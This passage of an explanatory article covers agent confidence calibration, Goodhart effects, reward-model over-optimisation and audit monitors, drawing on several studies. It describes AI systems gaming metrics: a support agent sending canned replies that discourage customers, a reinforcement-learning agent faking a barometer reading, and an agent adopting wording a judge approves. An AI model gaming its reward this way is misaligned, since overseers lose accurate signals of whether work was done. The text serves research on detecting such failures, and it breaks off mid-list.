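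Lin and colleagues define the value of an intervention as the expected utility if someone intervenes minus the expected utility if the agent continues, given everything that has happened so far. This difference is often more useful than the risk of failure. For example, a calibrated forecast can assign the same risk to a run where the agent is about to open the wrong file and one where it is about to email the wrong recipient, but a person can easily undo the first mistake and may not be able to undo the second.

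### Calibrated steps don't make a calibrated run

Suppose an agent's task has ten steps, the agent is right 95% of the time at each, and it says so. Its step forecasts are calibrated. If the run succeeds only when all ten steps are right, the overall success rate still depends on whether the errors fall in the same runs:

| Pattern of errors | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|
| All ten steps fail in the same 5% of runs | 95% |
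| Errors are independent | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% |
| Each step fails in a different 5% of runs | 50% |

When every step of a task must succeed, the task's success rate can't exceed that of the least reliable step or fall below one minus the sum of the steps' failure rates. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying their success rates gives 25%, but the true rate is 50% if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

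Multiplying the chances that individual steps are right gives the chance that all of them are right if each factor assumes that all earlier steps were right. Lin and colleagues measured how much this condition matters in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores through text commands. They counted a step as right if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the ordinary success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but 62% of runs had no wrong step by then. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. The products were too low because errors tended to occur in the same runs.

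Multiplying an agent's *stated* probabilities can cause the opposite error, because overconfidence compounds. In another experiment, where a model answered chains of four unrelated questions, calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the only condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence about single answers contributed about ten times as much to the error as the correlation did.

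The definition of a correct step matters too. If an agent can recover from a wrong step, even the 95% limit in the table no longer applies. Testers could instead count a step as correct if the run can still succeed afterwards. A run then succeeds exactly when every step is correct, but testers can't observe whether success is still possible.

### Stated confidence against a step counter

Testers can have the agent forecast at each step how the whole run will end, instead of combining its forecasts for individual steps. Lin and colleagues propose the *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error* (TC-ECE) for this. Testers pair the forecast at each checkpoint with the final outcome of that run, put the pairs into bins and calculate the ordinary calibration error. The rule for choosing checkpoints must not depend on the forecasts.

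They calculated it for four models. Two answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several documents, with at most six steps per question. The other two did chores in ALFWorld, with at most 50 steps per chore. For comparison, a simple statistical model predicted success from the step number alone. The table covers three of the four models.

| Model and tasks | Successful runs | TC-ECE, stated | TC-ECE, step number | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number |
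|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

The step number predicts outcomes well in ALFWorld because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue towards the limit. Llama's stated confidence had an AUROC below 0.5, which means that failed runs tended to receive higher forecasts than successful ones. On HotpotQA, neither difference between Qwen2.5-32B and the step number remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

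The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered more HotpotQA questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B, 72% against 66%, but its TC-ECE was twice as high, at 0.248. Its forecasts still ranked runs better than the step number, which carried almost no information because the runs averaged only 2.7 steps. So a more capable model can be worse calibrated, and stated confidence doesn't consistently add information beyond the step number. But the ALFWorld evidence comes from small models, and Lin and colleagues didn't test Gemini on long runs.

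For a fair test, a comparison model that counts steps must use only information available during the run. On HotpotQA, 77% of the runs that ended after three steps succeeded, but only 13% of those that reached the six-step limit did. Giving the model each run's final length would therefore also give it information about whether the run succeeded.

TC-ECE has its own weakness. It mixes early and late steps, so it can miss overconfidence late in a run. At the first HotpotQA step, Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts were 17 points too low on average, and by the sixth they were 32 points too high. In the ALFWorld runs, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts went from 12 points too low in the first ten steps to 42 points too high in the last ten. All four models were overconfident late in their runs, which is when someone might rely on the forecast to decide whether to step in. Recalibrating Qwen2.5-32B on all steps together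 reduced its TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting the average gap between forecasts and outcomes, with its sign, for each part of the run.

For Llama, recalibration turned nearly every forecast into 11%, the share of checkpoints that belonged to successful runs. The TC-ECE fell below 0.001, the best in the comparison, but the AUROC was 0.498, no better than guessing.

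### Training confidence on outcomes

Because agents' stated confidence is often uninformative, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent to make its confidence more informative in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* The agent used the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B and stated its chance of eventual success at every step. After the run, each forecast *c* earned a reward of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* was 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. The expected reward is highest when the agent states the true probability. If the true probability is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.76 on average and stating 95% earns about 0.64.

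In one version of the experiment, the agent trained on recordings of earlier runs. The AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in a set of text adventures called TextWorld, and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. But a model that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 respectively, so the trained confidence did better only in WebShop.

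In the other version, the agent trained on its own live runs in ALFWorld. Four variants of the reward reduced its calibration error from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, while its success rate stayed at about 20%. A control rewarded only for formatting its forecast correctly didn't improve. Much of the gain came from learning how rare success was. Failed runs last longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs. The agent's average forecast fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have had a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, compared with Brier scores of 0.044 to 0.054 for the trained agents.

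The agent did learn more than the average, though. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest forecasts, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. To find the source of this gain, Hathidara compared several attempts at the same task. In ALFWorld, the agent had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Hathidara had chosen the second ability as the main criterion before the experiment, and no variant met it. In TextWorld, the agent did get better at telling attempts apart during the first few steps. Each ALFWorld variant was trained only once, so the differences among them may be due to chance.

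The forecasts could help a company decide which tasks to give to a person from the start, but in ALFWorld they would be little help in deciding whether to abandon one attempt and try again.

### Hard and easy questions

Calibration can also vary with difficulty, which is hard to study because difficult questions usually differ from easy ones in other ways too. Michael and colleagues designed *LifeEval* to vary the difficulty alone. A model learns a person's sex and the age they have already reached, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so the testers can compare two probabilities without waiting for individual outcomes. (Their registered plan had been to score each answer as right or wrong.)

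Averaged over the 11 models, which companies released in 2024 and 2025, the results were:

| Allowed error | Stated probability | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Psychologists call this pattern in people the *hard-easy effect*. Confidence changes too little with difficulty, so forecasts are too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Any noisy estimate of one's own accuracy that varies less than the accuracy itself will produce the effect, even without a wish to appear competent.

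The five reasoning models did much better than the six chat models, with an average calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150. The correlation between stated and actual probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The life tables may have been in the models' training data, and a well-documented statistic may be easier for them to forecast than their own work. Across all six sets of questions, which included trivia, reading and logic, the models' average stated confidence was 88%, and 79% of their answers were correct.

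Because of the hard-easy effect, the average gap between confidence and accuracy depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a support agent investigates every ticket and always forecasts a 75% chance of solving it. It solves 90% of easy tickets and 60% of hard ones, so it looks calibrated when there are equal numbers of each. If hard tickets later make up 80% of the total, it will solve 66%, and its forecast will be 9 points too high even though the agent hasn't changed.

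### Testing again after a change

A change in the task mix, model or prompt is therefore a reason to repeat the test. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, studied a program that monitors a coding agent and stops the run once it is at least 95% confident of success or failure. Stopping early saves money only if that confidence is right. The data were 4,989 recorded runs by ten agents on 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Cao trained the program on runs by some of the agents and applied it to runs by others left out of the training data.

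Changing the agent usually made little difference to calibration. When the same trained program made predictions about two new agents, the median difference between their calibration gaps was 1.8 points for predictions of success and 3.9 for predictions of failure, after a correction for how often each agent succeeded. But two large errors, which an average over all ten agents would have hidden, persisted however Cao varied the training agents and tasks. The program was about 14 points overconfident when it predicted success for GPT-5 mini, and about 11 points overconfident when it predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6.

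Cao then tried to reproduce the two errors on TerminalBench, a different set of tasks that agents complete through a command line. The error in predicting failure didn't meet the criterion set in advance. The program never reached its 95% threshold for predicting success, so there were no success predictions to check. A developer who changes both the agent and the task can't assume that the old calibration or the old errors will carry over.

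## How optimising a metric breaks its link to the outcome

Optimising an agent further also changes it, and the change may break the link between its metric and the intended outcome. This can happen in several ways, and the remedy depends on which one has occurred.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects. Regressional and extremal effects can arise when someone selects cases with high scores without changing how anything works.

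A *regressional* effect occurs because a metric contains noise:

M = G + noise

Here M is the metric and G the goal. A high score is partly good luck, so the goal usually falls short of it. Suppose the company has many versions of its agent, whose true solution rates vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points. It audits 100 tickets for each version, which adds a chance error of about 4.6 points. If both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution, a version that scores 80% has an expected true rate of

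70 + 10 × 5² / (5² + 4.6²) ≈ 75%

The chosen version performs worse than expected, but it is still a better choice than an average one. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no metric avoids this effect, because every inexact metric diverges from the goal at high scores.

An *extremal* effect occurs when selection leads into a region where the familiar relationship no longer holds. In the simplest formula, the relationship changes at a threshold *a*:

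G = M + x if M ≤ *a*, and G = M + y if M > *a*

Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above the gauge's design limit, so its highest readings go with more damage than the usual relationship between readings and damage predicts. A metric can also mislead at extreme values because the model relating it to the outcome is too simple. Suppose a reply of *w* words solves 50 + 0.2*w* − 0.0004*w*² per cent of problems, and the company's records contain only replies of 50 to 150 words. Over that range the solution rate rises from 59% to 71%. A straight line through those two points predicts 89% at 300 words, but the true rate is 74%, and it falls to 50% at 500 words.

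A *causal* effect occurs when the person using the metric intervenes, and the intervention itself changes the relationship. This can happen at three places in a graph:

- **A shared cause** (goal ← X → metric). A teacher drills pupils in test technique, which influences their scores on two different tests. The scores then correlate less than before, because what remains of the relationship comes from other factors.
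- **An intermediary** (goal → X → metric). Fixing X makes the metric independent of the goal.
- **The metric itself.** A teacher changes the grades, which adds nothing to what the pupils have learned.

An *adversarial* effect requires someone whose goals differ from the regulator's. In the "cobra effect", an incentive leads that person to find Y, a cause of the metric that the regulator had overlooked (goal → metric ← Y). The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred them for the money.

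The other adversarial form needs no incentive. The regulator selects on M_R = G_R + X, and another party who knows this selects in advance on M_A = G_A × X. Suppose a contractor writes standard replies for the support desk and wants them to advertise its own product. It knows that the company will keep the replies with the most closures, and that discouraging replies get more closures. It therefore puts the advertisement in the discouraging half of the replies and leaves it out of the helpful half. As a result, every reply the company keeps carries the advertisement.

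The support agent's canned replies could belong to either of the last two types. If the developers had compared the two actions themselves and chosen canned replies for their closure rate, the failure would be of the causal type. If the developers rewarded closures and the agent learned the canned reply in training, the case resembles the cobra effect. The graph and the damage are the same in both cases, but in the second, blocking the canned reply may only lead the agent to another reply that discourages customers.

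### Which part of the causal model was wrong

Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* sorts failures by the mistake in the decision-maker's causal model. It distinguishes three kinds of error, any of which could affect the support desk. A structural error is in the variables or arrows, a functional error is in how strongly or in what way one variable affects another, and a randomness error is in the distribution of the background factors.

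| Mistaken part | Example at the support desk | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The developers omit the arrow from the action to "closed". | Whether the action can affect the metric without affecting the outcome |
| Function | They include the arrow but think 20% of unsolved customers give up after a canned reply, when 90% do. | How customers react to each reply |
| Randomness | They think 20% of tickets are hard, when 50% are. | The current mix of tickets |

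With the functional error, the developers would expect canned replies to close 52% of tickets and wrongly conclude that an agent optimised for closures will investigate.

An error about randomness does harm only if it changes which action looks best. Investigating solves more easy tickets and more hard ones, so if we ignore the resources it uses, it is better whatever the mix of easy and hard tickets. But suppose the resources for an investigation are worth 30 points of solution rate, and the agent can't see difficulty. If 20% of tickets are hard, the canned reply is better, with a net value of 58 points against 54 for investigating. If 50% are hard, investigating is better, with 45 points against 40.

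Mateusz also classifies failures by when the model went wrong. In a *learning failure*, the model was wrong from the start. In a *transfer failure*, the model was right but the world has since changed, for example because customers have become more persistent. In a *non-interference failure*, the decision-maker's own action invalidates the model. For example, customers might stop reporting problems after a month of canned replies. Strictly speaking, an intervention can't break a correct causal model, so an apparent break means the model left something out.

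Mateusz traces every Goodhart problem to a misunderstanding of causes, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant say that a causal Goodhart effect requires no uncertainty or misunderstanding. They disagree largely because they define the problem differently. Manheim and Garrabrant require only that a statistical relationship collapse, which people may foresee. Mateusz requires that the decision-maker, on learning the result, see that a different intervention would have been better. The version of the agent that scored 80% but really solves 75% shows a regressional effect by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, but it isn't a failure by Mateusz's, because the company still had no better choice.

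Developers can use Manheim and Garrabrant's types to decide how to change the optimisation. Larger audits reduce regressional effects, and staying within the range of past data avoids extremal ones. For causal and adversarial effects, developers need to close the path that bypasses the outcome or change the incentive. Mateusz's categories are more useful for repairing a model after a forecast has failed, since they separate a missing arrow from an outdated number. They fit the support agent less well if its developers already understood the graph. Training for closures would still produce canned replies, because the training process uses the score, not the developers' knowledge.

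### Correlation and matched improvement

A natural test of a metric is whether it still correlates with the outcome. In the support agent's logs, the correlation between a ticket being closed and being solved is about 0.59. After the switch to canned replies, it falls to about 0.21. The correlation remains positive because solved tickets always stay closed, but the share of tickets solved falls from 63.5% to 40%.

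Correlation can also drop while the outcome improves. Suppose a better standard reply solved 99% of tickets, and 90% of the remaining customers gave up. The correlation would be about 0.31, roughly half its value in the old logs, because so few tickets would be unsolved or open.

These correlations compare tickets handled by the same agent. Developers choose between agents, so they need to know whether a change that raises the metric also raises the outcome.

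| Change | Closures | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| From the old agent to canned replies for everyone | +10.6 points | −23.5 points |
| From the old agent to investigating everything | −3.4 points | +11.5 points |
| Better investigations of hard tickets, for an agent that always investigates | +4 points | +5 points |

Only the last change moves both quantities in the same direction. A developer who looked only at closures would accept the first and third changes and reject the second.

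The talk *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* centres on whether improvements in a surrogate, a metric that stands in for the real target, match improvements in the target. It analyses this with causal models of feedback. Its main example is the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine's speed. When the engine runs too fast, spinning weights swing outwards and reduce the steam, and when it slows down they let in more. This feedback matches the steam supply to the demand. Optimising a surrogate also relies on feedback, because developers propose a change, measure the surrogate and keep the change if the surrogate improves. This process stops being useful once improvements in the surrogate no longer match improvements in the target, however strongly the two are correlated.

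Matching is harder to measure than correlation. Logs from one agent are enough to calculate a correlation, but a test of matching requires outcomes under both versions, from an experiment or from logs that meet the requirements for off-policy evaluation. The result applies only to the changes tested. At the support desk, for example, better investigations and canned replies both raise the metric, but only better investigations pass the test.

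Medical researchers call this problem the *surrogate paradox*. A treatment improves a surrogate measure that is positively associated with patients' health, yet the treatment does harm. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack, because survivors with many irregular beats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the beats, but in the randomised Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo.

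The paradox can arise in three ways:

- A hidden common cause produces the association, so improving the surrogate does nothing for health.
- The treatment harms patients by a path that bypasses the surrogate.
- The treatment improves the surrogate in patients for whom it matters little, and worsens it in those for whom it matters a lot.

Canned replies follow the second pattern, except that closure comes after the agent has solved the problem or failed to, whereas a medical surrogate usually lies between treatment and health. Even a strong positive correlation does not rule out harm in either case.

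### When extreme scores come from errors

When an optimiser can choose among a huge number of outputs, rather than the few actions considered so far, the result may depend on how often the metric makes very large errors. The *tail* of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, their probability shrinks at least exponentially. In a heavy-tailed distribution it shrinks more slowly, so a single value can be enormous.

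Suppose the score is the outcome plus an independent error, and the outcome follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the error has the same distribution, a score of 10 implies an expected outcome of 5, and a score of 20 implies 10. If the error instead follows Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, a score of 10 implies an expected outcome of about 0.4, and a score of 20 only about 0.2. The expected outcome falls as the score rises from 10 to 20 because a huge error is so much more likely than a huge outcome.

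*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the metric is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The tails of the discrepancy between goal and metric determine which form applies.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They represent optimisation as keeping only cases whose score exceeds a threshold *m*, then raise *m*, and define four results:

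| Result | As the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The metric stays correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum. |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum. |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum. |
| Strong | The expected goal approaches its minimum. |

If goal and error are jointly normal with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, then for high thresholds

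E[G | M > *m*] ≈ *m*(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error (*a* > *b*), which is the benign case. For example, let *a* = 1, *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0. The metric's correlation with the goal is 0.89 across all cases, but only about 0.2 among those that score above 10. The average outcome in that high-scoring group is still about 8, so a developer who stopped optimising the metric when the correlation disappeared would give up large gains.

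The condition *a* > *b* is essential. If *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the formula gives −*m*/4, so each extra point of score lowers the expected outcome by a quarter of a point. This happens even though all the tails are light, because the error is large where the outcome is poor. The same is true at the support desk, where customers give up most often after the reply that solves the fewest problems.

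In their other case, the goal is light-tailed with an average of 1. The error is heavy-tailed with a minimum of 1, and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Among cases that score above a high threshold *m*, the expected goal falls roughly as 1/*m*^(*s*−1), where a larger *s* means a lighter error tail. At a threshold of 100, it is about 0.0001 with *s* = 3 and about 0.000001 with *s* = 4, so a lighter tail makes the decline faster in this example. This is a single constructed example, and the result depends as much on the relationship between goal and error as on the tail.

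### Why a penalty on change may not help

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They fit a reward model to people's judgements of replies, then train the language model to maximise that reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model:

E[reward] − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

The *KL divergence* is the average of log(*p*/*q*) over the new model's replies, where *p* is a reply's probability under the new model and *q* is its probability under the original. The penalty is meant to keep the new model's replies similar to those the reward model was trained on.

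*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed. For any target reward and any limit on the KL divergence, however small, some model exceeds the target and stays within the limit. The construction gives replies with rewards above a high threshold *t* a combined probability of 1/*t*, so they add at least about 1 to the average reward. The table shows the resulting KL divergence if rewards above *t* originally had a probability of 1/*t*³ (heavy tail) or e^(−*t*) (light tail).

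| Threshold *t* | New share of replies above *t* | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the new model's divergence from the original falls towards zero as the threshold rises. It writes almost exactly what the original did, apart from an occasional reply with an extremely high reward. If the true outcome is light-tailed, such a small change can't improve it much, so the average reward is high but the average outcome is about the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, although in this result the outcome merely fails to improve.

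They also prove that if the outcome and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the outcome has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the expected outcome grow without limit.

The error must be independent of the outcome, and averaging zero at every level of the outcome is not enough. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the outcome has a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the outcome is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre cases, because only they have errors. As selection gets stricter, the expected outcome seems to tend to 1, since the better mediocre cases need a smaller error to pass. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but with either limit the expected outcome eventually stops rising.

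To find out which case applies in practice, they scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, and 16,000 replies from a chat model with one of them. The rewards looked light-tailed in all but one set, which was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A model that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, while its KL divergence would increase by more than 13. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it, because the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences and larger reward models may behave differently.

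The theorem also establishes only that such models exist. Training may find other models with high rewards, including good ones. The support agent's failure does not involve tails, since a ticket is either closed or not. Capping a reward removes extreme errors but does not remove an easy way to earn the reward.

### Over-optimisation curves

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this kind of decline in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised a language model against a proxy, and recorded the scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

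The proxy score continued to rise, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. They described the gold score as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model:

- for choosing the highest-scoring of several replies: *d*(α − β*d*)
- for reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and further selection lowers it. Larger proxies generally allowed more optimisation before the gold score declined.

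The gold model made continuous measurement possible, but its score isn't the intended outcome. An optimised reply might exploit a weakness that the gold model and its proxies share, and the curves wouldn't show the damage. Developers also can't use a curve fitted to one set of models to predict where the curve for another set will peak.

Kwa and colleagues point out that their theorem predicts no decline when errors are light-tailed and independent. They think the most likely explanation of the curves is that the errors aren't independent, because the features that earn undeserved reward may also make replies worse. Another possibility is that the reward models in the 2022 experiments had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

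### An agent that presses the barometer

Those curves come from an imperfect reward. An agent can also mistake a sign of success for a cause of it when the reward is exactly right. Ashton showed this with a simulated dog in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

The dog wants to go for a walk. It gets a reward of 8 for walking in the sun without a coat, 4 for walking in the rain with one, and −8 for wearing the wrong clothing. High air pressure makes sunshine likely, but the dog sees only a barometer, which is right 90% of the time. It can leave with or without a coat, or it can wait, which subtracts 1 from its reward. It can also press a button that sets the barometer to "high" but has no effect on the weather. Pressing the button also subtracts 1.

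If pressure varies independently from one period to the next, a genuine high reading means an 82% chance of sun, and leaving without a coat is worth 5.1 on average. After the dog presses the button, the chance of sun is 50% and leaving without a coat is worth 0 on average. The best strategy is to wait for a genuine high reading.

Ashton trained two standard learning algorithms, DQN and A2C, at their default settings. DQN can learn from another policy's experience (*off-policy*), whereas A2C learns only about the policy it is currently following (*on-policy*).

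| Pressure | Algorithm | Runs that learned to press | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent each period | DQN | 10 of 10 | 2.05 |
| Independent each period | A2C | 0 of 10 | 4.15 |
| Persists 75% of the time | DQN | 10 of 10 | 0.87 |
| Persists 75% of the time | A2C | 0 of 10 | 3.58 |

When Ashton let the agents see the pressure itself, DQN never learned to press the button.

Ashton's proposed explanation is that DQN learns from random samples of stored past experience. Each stored case contains the current reading but not the previous action, so genuine high readings and faked ones look identical. Their average value is well above zero, so producing a high reading seems worthwhile. A2C trains on its current behaviour, so when it presses the button often, it also learns how poorly the resulting readings predict the weather.

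The experiment doesn't separate that explanation from others, because the two algorithms differ in more than whether they are off-policy, and Ashton tested only one of each kind. But the results show that a correct reward isn't enough if the agent can't observe what caused a favourable signal. Giving DQN a record of its previous action might solve the problem, because it could then tell the two kinds of reading apart.

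### Training, selection and prompts

Developers can improve a score without training the model. They can generate several replies and return the one with the highest score (*best-of-n selection*), or search for a prompt that leads to higher scores. Training can change the model most, but that doesn't necessarily make it the most dangerous of the three methods.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows that an optimised model's distance from the original limits how much the scorer's average overestimate can increase, but doesn't determine the increase. If the scorer's errors span a range of width *W* and the optimised model's KL divergence from the original is *D*, the average overestimate can increase by at most *W*√(*D*/2). With *W* = 1 and *D* = 0.02, the limit is 0.1. A model closer to the original can still have a larger increase than a more distant one if it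 has moved towards outputs the scorer overrates and the more distant one hasn't.

Wahi demonstrates this with an exact calculation for a model that has five possible outputs:

| Output | Original probability | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

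Scorer A overrates two rare outputs, and scorer B overrates the most common one. The original model has an average quality of 0.31. One formula represents training and can shift probability freely among the outputs. Another represents a change of prompt and can shift probability in only one direction, by a limited amount. Selection takes the highest-scoring of up to 4,096 outputs.

| Method | Scorer A, highest quality reached | Scorer A, strongest optimisation | Scorer B, strongest optimisation |
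|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompt | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Prompting does less harm with scorer A because a prompt can't shift the model's outputs far enough to concentrate them on the rare bad ones. With scorer B, half of the model's outputs already contain the exploit, so a little optimisation is enough to reach it. Quality falls from the start under all three methods, rather than rising first as it does in the over-optimisation curves.

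The calculation contains no neural network, so it can't show how often real training or prompt searches find such errors. Wahi also reports a real case, from earlier work, which shows that prompts people can read can still be unsafe. A revised prompt raised a model judge's approval rate for an agent's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The agent had adopted wording that the judge tended to approve, but its precision in identifying defects hadn't changed.

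Combining methods can make the problem worse. A prompt may turn a rare exploit into a common one, selection may then favour it, and training on the selected replies can make it permanent. Wahi therefore recommends testing the combined system even if developers have tested each part. Limits on prompt length or the number of edits don't replace that test, because one short instruction can change behaviour substantially.

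### Limiting the pressure

Even if stronger optimisation eventually does harm, weaker optimisation may still be useful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a version of this claim, which they call Goldilocks' Law, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*.

The first result is that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward for outcomes does worse than a policy chosen without any information, unless the reward contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about similar ones. An extension allows perfect generalisation within groups of outcomes but none between them. Real preferences lie somewhere between these extremes, and how much information the reward needs depends on where they lie.

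Goldilocks' Law concerns a less capable agent. Let P₀ be an even mixture of the best policies available without information. The agent chooses the mixture P that maximises

λ × E[metric] − KL(P ‖ P₀)

where λ is the *optimisation pressure*. Suppose the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in their true value. Then, however little information the metric may contain, some metric and some positive pressure give a better expected result than P₀. Marklund and colleagues prove this with a metric equal to a small fraction of the true reward plus independent noise. Such a metric is very inaccurate but right on average, so a little pressure favours the better policies.

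The theorem doesn't guarantee that every imperfect metric helps at low pressure. The formulas imply that a tiny increase in pressure from zero changes the outcome in proportion to the covariance between metric and outcome *across policies*. The constructed metric makes that covariance positive on average. At the support desk, the covariance is negative because the policy that closes more tickets solves fewer problems. If the agent starts with an even mix of canned replies and investigations, any pressure makes the outcome worse.

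The pattern in the theorem appears when the agent starts from a different mix of actions. Suppose it sends a canned reply to one in 1,000 tickets, and for the rest is equally likely to run an ordinary investigation or the better kind, which solves 70% of hard tickets.

| Pressure λ | Solved, starting with half canned replies | Solved, starting with 0.1% canned replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.5% | 77.5% |
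| 20 | 42.0% | 78.1% |
| 40 | 40.1% | 75.9% |
| 100 | 40.0% | 40.9% |

In the second case, moderate pressure shifts the agent towards better investigations, but strong pressure makes it mostly send the canned reply, which was previously rare. In both columns, closures keep rising as the pressure increases, so the developers can't find the best pressure by watching closures.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate this breaking point in advance. Training never achieves its objective exactly, and no formal objective captures everything its developers intend. They say that unless someone can describe the resulting gap mathematically, we can't distinguish it from one that leads to harm under strong optimisation. They conclude that general-purpose AI systems need a principled limit on optimisation. They also suggest that a harmful gap is plausibly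 the default. But being unable to rule one out doesn't make it the default, and the rewards that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed in all but one ambiguous set.

Their point about location holds even in the support desk example. If the agent had started with one canned reply in a million tickets instead of one in 1,000, a pressure of 100 would give a solution rate of 78.3% instead of 40.9%. An ordinary test of a few hundred tickets would probably contain no canned replies in either case, so the developers couldn't tell the two agents apart.

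## Monitors that check the true outcome on a sample

Developers who can't predict when further optimisation will start to do harm can still check regularly whether it has. The most direct way is to audit a random sample of cases and raise an alarm when the intended outcome gets worse. Auditing takes more work than watching the figures that training already produces, but those figures can look good while the outcome collapses.

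### Why the training charts can look healthy

During reinforcement learning, developers usually watch the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model. The reward is the metric, so it rises whether the agent improves the outcome or games the metric. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, but not in which direction. At the support desk, an agent that always sends the canned reply and one that always investigates both have a KL divergence of 1.2 from the old agent. The first earns a higher reward, although it solves only 40% of problems and the second solves 75%.

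A small divergence doesn't rule out a problem either. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on legal questions and rewarded it for sounding like a lawyer. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the divergence stayed below 0.01.

Programming errors can also go unnoticed in the charts. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a one-line mistake in TRL, a widely used training library. The code used a sequence average where the calculation needed a separate value for each token. The loss fell normally and the model seemed to improve. A contributor found the mistake only by comparing the code with a published specification.

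### The parts of an audit monitor

At the support desk, an audit monitor could work like this:

1. Software draws a random *sample* of closed tickets after the agent has finished with them, so the agent can't treat audited tickets differently.
2. An auditor gives each ticket a *label*, solved or unsolved, by asking the customer or checking the account. The auditor doesn't see the agent's score or which version of the agent handled the ticket.
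3. A *baseline* period shows what is normal. In the old logs, the agent had solved 76% of closed tickets.
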